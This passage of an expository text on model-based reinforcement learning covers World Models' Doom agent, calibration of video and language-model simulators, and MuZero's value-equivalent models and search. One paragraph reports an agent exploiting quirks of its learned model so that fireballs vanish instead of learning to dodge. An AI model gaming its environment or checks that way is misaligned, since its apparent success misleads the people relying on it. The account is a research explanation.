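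The best-known example comes from *World Models*, the 2018 paper in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent for the game *Doom* entirely inside a learned model. Monsters throw fireballs from across a room, and the agent has to dodge them for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. The model was the recurrent mixture network mentioned earlier, trained on 10,000 episodes of random play. Here it also predicted whether the agent would die.

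The researchers varied the temperature $\tau$, which controls how random the samples are. At $\tau = 1$ the model samples with the probabilities it learned. The usual rule raises each component's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so low temperatures favour the most likely component. The second column of the table shows how this changes the probability of an event with a learned probability of 10%, such as a monster throwing a fireball. The scores are averages over 100 episodes.

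| Temperature | Chance of drawing a 10% event | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | almost 0 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 1.2% | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 10% | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 13% | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 16% | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the agents trained in the two lowest-temperature models did no better than chance. At $\tau = 0.1$ the monsters in the model never fired, because the sampler never left the mixture components in which nothing happens. Every policy got a nearly perfect score in the model, so the agent had no reason to learn to dodge.

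In early experiments, the agent also found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Its access to the recurrent network's internal state made such flaws easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells this as an example of an agent exploiting a network's quirks instead of learning the game. More randomness makes these tricks less reliable, which may be why the agent did best at a temperature slightly above 1, where the model was harder than the real game. But the researchers had to compare scores in the real game at five temperatures to find the best one, whereas an agent that could only use its model would have chosen $\tau = 0.1$.

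### Do current models reproduce known odds?

Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *CaliBench*, tested whether six leading video generators produce random events at the right rates. They used nine scenes, most of which have textbook odds, such as a die thrown into a box, a ball falling through rows of pegs and a roulette wheel. Each generator made 32 videos from the same picture and prompt with different random seeds. A vision-language model then read off the outcomes, and it agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 162 videos. The score for each scene is the total variation distance, the share of probability that is in the wrong place:

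$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i|$$

Thirty-two fair throws of the die would score about 0.16 by chance alone, while the generators scored between 0.28 and 0.83. The worst, Google's Veo 3.1, produced the same face in all 32 videos and also made a person at a T-junction turn the same way every time. Of the 44 combinations of scene and generator with enough readable videos, 28 differed significantly from the true odds. Most generators put too much probability on a few outcomes. No generator was best on every scene, and one sent a ball down each branch of a fork exactly half the time.

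With only 32 videos, the test reliably detects only large errors, so the other 16 combinations are not necessarily accurate. The tests did not include a planner, but a planner that used Veo 3.1 to decide on a bet would treat that one face as a certainty. The guidance setting, which controls how closely a video follows its prompt, could be lowered on only one generator. Lowering it spread the outcomes more evenly but left fewer videos with a readable result.

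Researchers also plan with language models as simulators, asking them what would happen next. Zhao and colleagues asked 11 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to draw numbers from 15 stated distributions. When the models were asked for one number at a time, in 1,000 separate requests, ten of them failed on every distribution. One distribution gave a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise, the same odds as the ball machine. Eight of the models had an error of about 0.3 on it, which is what a model that always answered 1 would get.

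Most models came much closer on this task when they produced all 1,000 numbers in one response, probably because they could adjust to the numbers they had already written. A planner usually can't benefit from this, because it needs independent draws from different states. Zhao and colleagues conclude that applications that need statistical guarantees should use external tools for sampling. A planner could, for example, get the probability of each outcome from the language model and use an ordinary random number generator to make the draw. This would fix the sampling, but the language model would still have to get the probabilities right without being given them.

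## Why do deterministic models often do well in random environments?

Deterministic models may do well in random environments because they don't have to predict the average outcome, so they can avoid the errors that averaging causes. MuZero, for example, searches with a model that returns the same latent state for a given sequence of actions, regardless of random events. The model can return any latent state that has the right value, and the agent discards that state as soon as it sees the real outcome. MuZero performed nearly as well on Atari games after researchers added randomness to them, but it fell well behind Stochastic MuZero in 2048.

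### Atari with unreliable controls

The standard Atari simulator is deterministic, so an agent might do well by learning fixed sequences of moves. To check whether MuZero relied on this, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it on *Ms. Pacman* with sticky actions, where each step has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of using the agent's new choice. MuZero reached similar scores with and without sticky actions, over five training runs each.

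DeepMind researchers later ran MuZero with sticky actions on 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%, the median score was 693% with sticky actions and 742% without. The mean barely changed, at 2,188% and 2,184%. Scores in individual games changed far more. With sticky actions, the score in *Chopper Command* fell from about 962,000 to 8,900, while the score in *Zaxxon* rose from less than 1 to about 58,000. Since the changes went both ways, much of the difference is probably variation between training runs.

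Sticky actions add only mild randomness, however. When an agent switches direction and holds the new one, the game responds a third of a step late on average, and there is no randomness while the agent keeps pressing the same direction. The delay also seldom changes the best next action, which is usually to press the same direction again, whereas a new tile in 2048 often changes it.

MuZero also depends less on its model in *Ms. Pacman* than in board games. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network with 50 simulations per move, then tested it with shorter and longer searches. Searching improved play, but by much less than in Go. An agent that needs little lookahead can play well even if its model handles chance badly, so the Atari results are only weak evidence that the model handles randomness well.

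### Choosing a state for its value

The stronger argument rests on value equivalence, the idea behind MuZero's training, which Grimm and colleagues formalised in 2020. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, use it to analyse MuZero's learned model. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if it gives the correct Bellman update for every combination of the two:

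$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model},\pi}[\,r + \gamma v(s')\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{environment},\pi}[\,r + \gamma v(s')\,]$$

A longer version of the definition requires the correct update over $k$ steps.

The definition gets stricter as the sets of policies and value functions grow. If the equation has to hold for every policy and every possible value function, the model must reproduce the full distribution of next states. If it has to hold only for value functions that are linear in the features, an expectation model is enough. For a single value function, the model only needs to return the correct average reward and a state whose value equals the average value of the true next states.

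In the robot and pillar example, position $y$ has value $20y^2 - 10$, with the pillar at 0. Suppose an action takes the robot to 0 or 1 with equal probability. These positions have values −10 and 10, so the average value is 0. An expectation model returns the average position, 0.5, which has value −5. A value-equivalent model can return position 0.71, which has a value of about 0. The robot never reaches 0.71, and 0.71 is not the average position, but it gives the planner the correct average value.

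A model can learn to return such a state from a loss that compares values instead of positions:

$$\big(v(f(s,a)) - v(s')\big)^2$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the model's prediction and $s'$ is the real next state. Squared error still produces an average, but now of values. The value function is applied before the averaging, so its curvature causes no error. This is the loss of Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning (IterVAML), which Amir-massoud Farahmand proposed in 2018. MuZero uses a similar loss, but builds its target from the real rewards that follow $s'$ and a later value estimate, and trains the value function together with the model.

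### A proof that one state is enough

In 2017 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues conjectured that a deterministic model could be value-equivalent in a random environment. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proof, and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a wider analysis of value-aware losses.

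The proof needs four conditions. The set of states must be compact (for states made of numbers, this means closed and bounded) and connected, so that it doesn't fall into separate pieces. The probabilities of the next states must change smoothly as the current state changes. The encoder $\phi$, which turns states into latent states, must be continuous and give every state a different latent state. The value function $v$ must be continuous too. Then there is a function $f^*$ such that, for every state $x$ with next state $x'$,

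$$v(f^*(\phi(x))) = \mathbb{E}[\,v(\phi(x'))\,|\,x\,]$$

The right-hand side is an average of values, so it lies between the lowest and highest latent-state values. A continuous function on a connected set takes every value between its lowest and highest, just as a road that climbs from 100 to 500 metres must pass through 300. So at least one latent state has the required value. A standard theorem then lets us choose one such state for each $x$ so that $f^*$ is regular enough to integrate.

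The same function also minimises the IterVAML loss, since that loss is lowest when the predicted state has the average value.

The conditions exclude cases like the cliff path. Every point on the path is worth 10 and every point beyond the edge is worth −1,000, so no position is worth −0.1, the correct value of the shortcut. A neural network's value function is continuous, so it would equal −0.1 somewhere near the edge, but it would be so steep there that a tiny error in the predicted position would change the value by hundreds.

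The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but Voelcker and colleagues warn that learning it may be very hard. The proof also covers only one value function at a time. If the value of the robot's position changed to $y$, the average value would be 0.5, but the model would still return 0.71. MuZero partly avoids this problem by training its model and value function together, so the model can adapt as the values change.

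Many of MuZero's successors add an auxiliary loss, because a model learns slowly from values alone when rewards are rare. This loss trains the model to predict the encoding of the real next observation. It is usually a squared error, which is minimized by predicting the average encoding, so the model is partly an expectation model again. Voelcker and colleagues point out that this loss and the value loss agree in general only if the value function is linear in the latent features, the condition that Wan and colleagues found for expectation models.

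### What one state leaves out

A plan can be wrong even when the value one step ahead is correct. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a two-step example. Whatever the agent does first, it reaches state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In C, the rewards are reversed. An agent that observes its state can always get a reward of 1.

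A deterministic model has to represent both outcomes with one latent state. Giving that state a value of 1 meets the conditions of the value-equivalence proof, and 1 is the correct value for an agent that reacts to the state it reaches. But a planner that looks one step further also needs the reward for each action from the latent state. If the plan ignores whether the agent is in A or C, each action gives an average reward of 0.5. No real state could have a value of 1 if neither of its actions gave more than 0.5, because the value of acting well in a real state equals the value of its best action. The planner therefore gets the right answer if it stops at the first step, but the wrong one if it continues.

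Jiang's wrong model always moves the agent to a third state, B, where both actions give a reward of 0.5. Under this model, the policy that reacts has a value of 0.5 instead of 1, yet the MuZero-style loss is lower for it than for the true model. Suppose the data come from an agent that acts at random. The wrong model predicts 0.5 when the real reward is 0 or 1, so its squared error is always 0.25. The true model samples A or C independently of which one occurred, and half the time it samples the other one. Its prediction is then off by 1, which makes its average squared error 0.5. These are already the errors with unlimited data, so more data would not change the ranking.

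### How the usual loss penalises randomness

The true model lost because the loss charged it for its own randomness. Voelcker and colleagues derive this charge in general. Let $U$ be the value of a next state sampled from the model and $W$ the value of the real next state. Given the current state and action, the two are independent, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(U - W)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[U] - \mathbb{E}[W])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(U) + \mathrm{Var}(W)$$

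The loss is supposed to measure the squared difference, and $\mathrm{Var}(W)$ doesn't depend on the model. But $\mathrm{Var}(U)$ does, so a model can lower its loss by becoming less random, even if this makes its average value wrong.

The ball machine throws the ball 10 metres 70% of the time and 0 metres otherwise, and each throw is worth its distance. If the model samples 10 metres with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, its average squared error is $70 - 40q$. The correct model, with $q = 0.7$, has a loss of 42, while a model that always predicts 10 metres has a loss of 30. Training therefore pushes $q$ to 1, and the planner values the machine at 10 instead of 7. A deterministic model that predicts 7 metres has a loss of only 21 and gives the right value. Deterministic models therefore do better than sample models under this loss partly because it penalises sample models for matching the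 true probabilities.

Averaging several samples before comparing them with the real value reduces the problem. With $k$ samples, the charge is $\mathrm{Var}(U)/k$, and the best $q$ is 0.9 for two samples and 0.77 for four. Voelcker and colleagues remove the charge altogether by estimating it from the samples and subtracting it. With $\bar v$ as the average of the $k$ sampled values, the corrected loss is

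$$\big(\bar v - v(x')\big)^2 - \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(v(\hat x_i) - \bar v\big)^2$$

The correction needs at least two samples, because a single sample has no spread to measure. The agent usually can't get a second outcome from the real environment for the same state and action, but it can draw any number from its own model. For the ball machine, the corrected loss averages 21 for the correct model and 30 for the one that always predicts 10 metres. The formula above follows the paper's proof. The formula in the paper's main text, read literally, subtracts $k-1$ times as much. The two formulas are the same for two samples, but with four samples the main-text formula would reward extra randomness.

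The correction makes the average value right but does not make the samples realistic. A model that always predicted a landing at 7 metres would also have a corrected loss of 21. If an agent needs the model to sample each outcome at its true frequency, the model still has to be trained with something like a likelihood loss.

MuZero's loss has a further problem with sample models, because it also trains the value function at the sampled state. Suppose the model of the ball machine is perfect. When it samples a long throw, the real ball still drops at 0 metres 30% of the time, and the loss then trains the value of a landing at 10 metres towards 0. Since the sample gives no information about the real throw, the values of both landings would settle at 7. The average over outcomes stays correct, but the value function no longer rates a long throw above a drop. A deterministic model predicts only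 one state, and 7 is its correct value. Subtracting the variance doesn't solve the problem for sample models, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and training the value function with ordinary updates that don't mix the two outcomes.

They tested the correction on small random problems with 50 states, each leading to 10 others, and estimated the value of a fixed policy. Across 1,000 problems per setting, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value error, except when the environment was almost deterministic. The uncorrected MuZero loss did badly even in deterministic environments because the models started out very random, which confirms that the error comes from randomness in the model.

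The larger test used three simulated humanoid tasks and four simulated dog tasks, with at least 20 training runs for each. The deterministic and Gaussian models both had 512 latent features, and the correction used four samples. The correction clearly improved the humanoid agents trained with a MuZero-style loss and had less effect on the dog agents. The best humanoid agents used deterministic models and the IterVAML loss, while Gaussian models did better on the dog tasks.

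The simulators in these tasks are deterministic, so the Gaussian models' advantage did not come from representing randomness in the environment. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that random predictions make it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors. The results are good evidence that the correction helps train sample models, but they don't measure how much a sample model gains when the environment is random. In their 2023 paper, Voelcker and colleagues added randomness to simulated robots and found that the bias in MuZero's value learning measurably reduced performance.

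### Does the criticism apply to Stochastic MuZero?

Voelcker and colleagues list Stochastic MuZero among the methods that changed the model without changing the loss. But their derivation assumes that the model draws its outcome independently of the real one, whereas Stochastic MuZero takes each training code from the real next observation. With dependent outcomes, the average loss has an additional term:

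$$\mathbb{E}[(U - W)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[U] - \mathbb{E}[W])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(U) + \mathrm{Var}(W) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(U, W)$$

If the code identifies where the ball landed, $U$ and $W$ are always equal and the whole expression is zero. The correct model is not penalized for its randomness, and only real long throws update the value of a long throw. A separate likelihood loss trains the probabilities of the codes. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to this form.

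A weaker version of the objection applies to Stochastic MuZero, because outcomes that share a code still share one latent state, as in MuZero. Voelcker and colleagues also object that the straight-through estimator is biased, so training may not reach the best model even if the loss is sound. Stochastic MuZero's strong results in 2048 suggest that this bias is small in practice, at least when there are enough codes for every outcome.

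### How the search hides the model's errors

MuZero begins a new search from the latest real observation before every move, so real outcomes soon replace the ones it predicted. In FuzzyBear, MuZero has already seen the bear when it decides whether to hug it, so the model's errors about bears can affect only the earlier decision to go into the forest.

Rezende and colleagues examined MuZero's search trees for that decision and found several reasons why it did surprisingly well with a confounded model. Most importantly, the network correctly estimates the value of going into the forest, because the agent's returns after that choice average over both bears. The errors begin one step deeper, in the value of going into the forest and then hugging the bear.

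In one version of the test, the bear is a teddy bear 55% of the time, and staying at home pays 0.6. An agent that hugs only teddy bears earns 0.55 in the forest, so it should stay at home. The first simulation that enters the forest returns the correct 0.55, which makes the search less likely to go there again. If later simulations enter it again and continue to hugging, each returns a value close to 1. The table shows the average for the forest if this happens every time.

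| Simulations through the forest | Average value | Better than staying at home? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | no |
| 2 | 0.78 | yes |
| 5 | 0.91 | yes |
| 10 | 0.96 | yes |

The correct estimate protects the agent only while the search is small, because its weight in the average shrinks with every visit. The policy prior, the network's prediction of what the agent will do, also helps when teddy bears are less common than grizzlies. The agent then usually runs away, so the prior steers the search away from hugging and its inflated value. When teddy bears are more common, the prior steers the search towards hugging. Expectimax search, which has neither protection, went wrong as soon as it searched deep enough to include the choice in the forest.

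The policy prior also protects MuZero from ordinary model errors. He et al. studied 80 trained agents on deterministic versions of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game *Breakout*. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. Predictions were accurate for one or two steps but got worse over longer sequences, even for the agent's own behaviour. Errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. On the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were also poor at judging the better policies the agents learned later.

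A result from Jiang helps explain why unfamiliar sequences are so hard. A model that learns from states and actions can combine experience from different episodes, but a model trained with a loss that replays action sequences learns about each sequence largely separately. If an agent chooses between two actions at random, any particular sequence of 20 actions comes up about once in a million attempts. Jiang proves that training with such a loss can take exponentially many episodes, even in a deterministic environment where the data cover the states and actions well.

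He and colleagues then removed the prior, so the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value network with simulated play inside the model, to measure the model's own contribution. The search failed completely on the landing task and *Breakout*, and did much worse on the pole task than the same search with the true rules. With the prior restored, planning improved the agent's play on the pole and landing tasks, though by less than with the true rules. On *Breakout*, planning did no better than the prior alone. On the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that the prior kept the search on paths where the model made smaller errors. They suspect that MuZero's model is useful mainly because it gives the agent a richer way to represent values and policies.

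Averaging over the tree hides other errors. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with a decoder that turns latent states back into images. In Atari games, the images became much less accurate beyond the five steps used in training. In Go, the average of 15 or 30 successive value predictions was much more accurate than a single prediction many steps ahead, because some predictions were too high and others too low. In *Pong*, averaging made no difference because the errors tended to be in the same direction. The errors in the bear example are also all in the same direction, so longer searches make them worse.

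Longer searches kept improving MuZero's play in Go and in Gomoku, a simpler board game. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman*, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the benefit of search in *Ms. Pacman* using an agent trained with 50 simulations per move.
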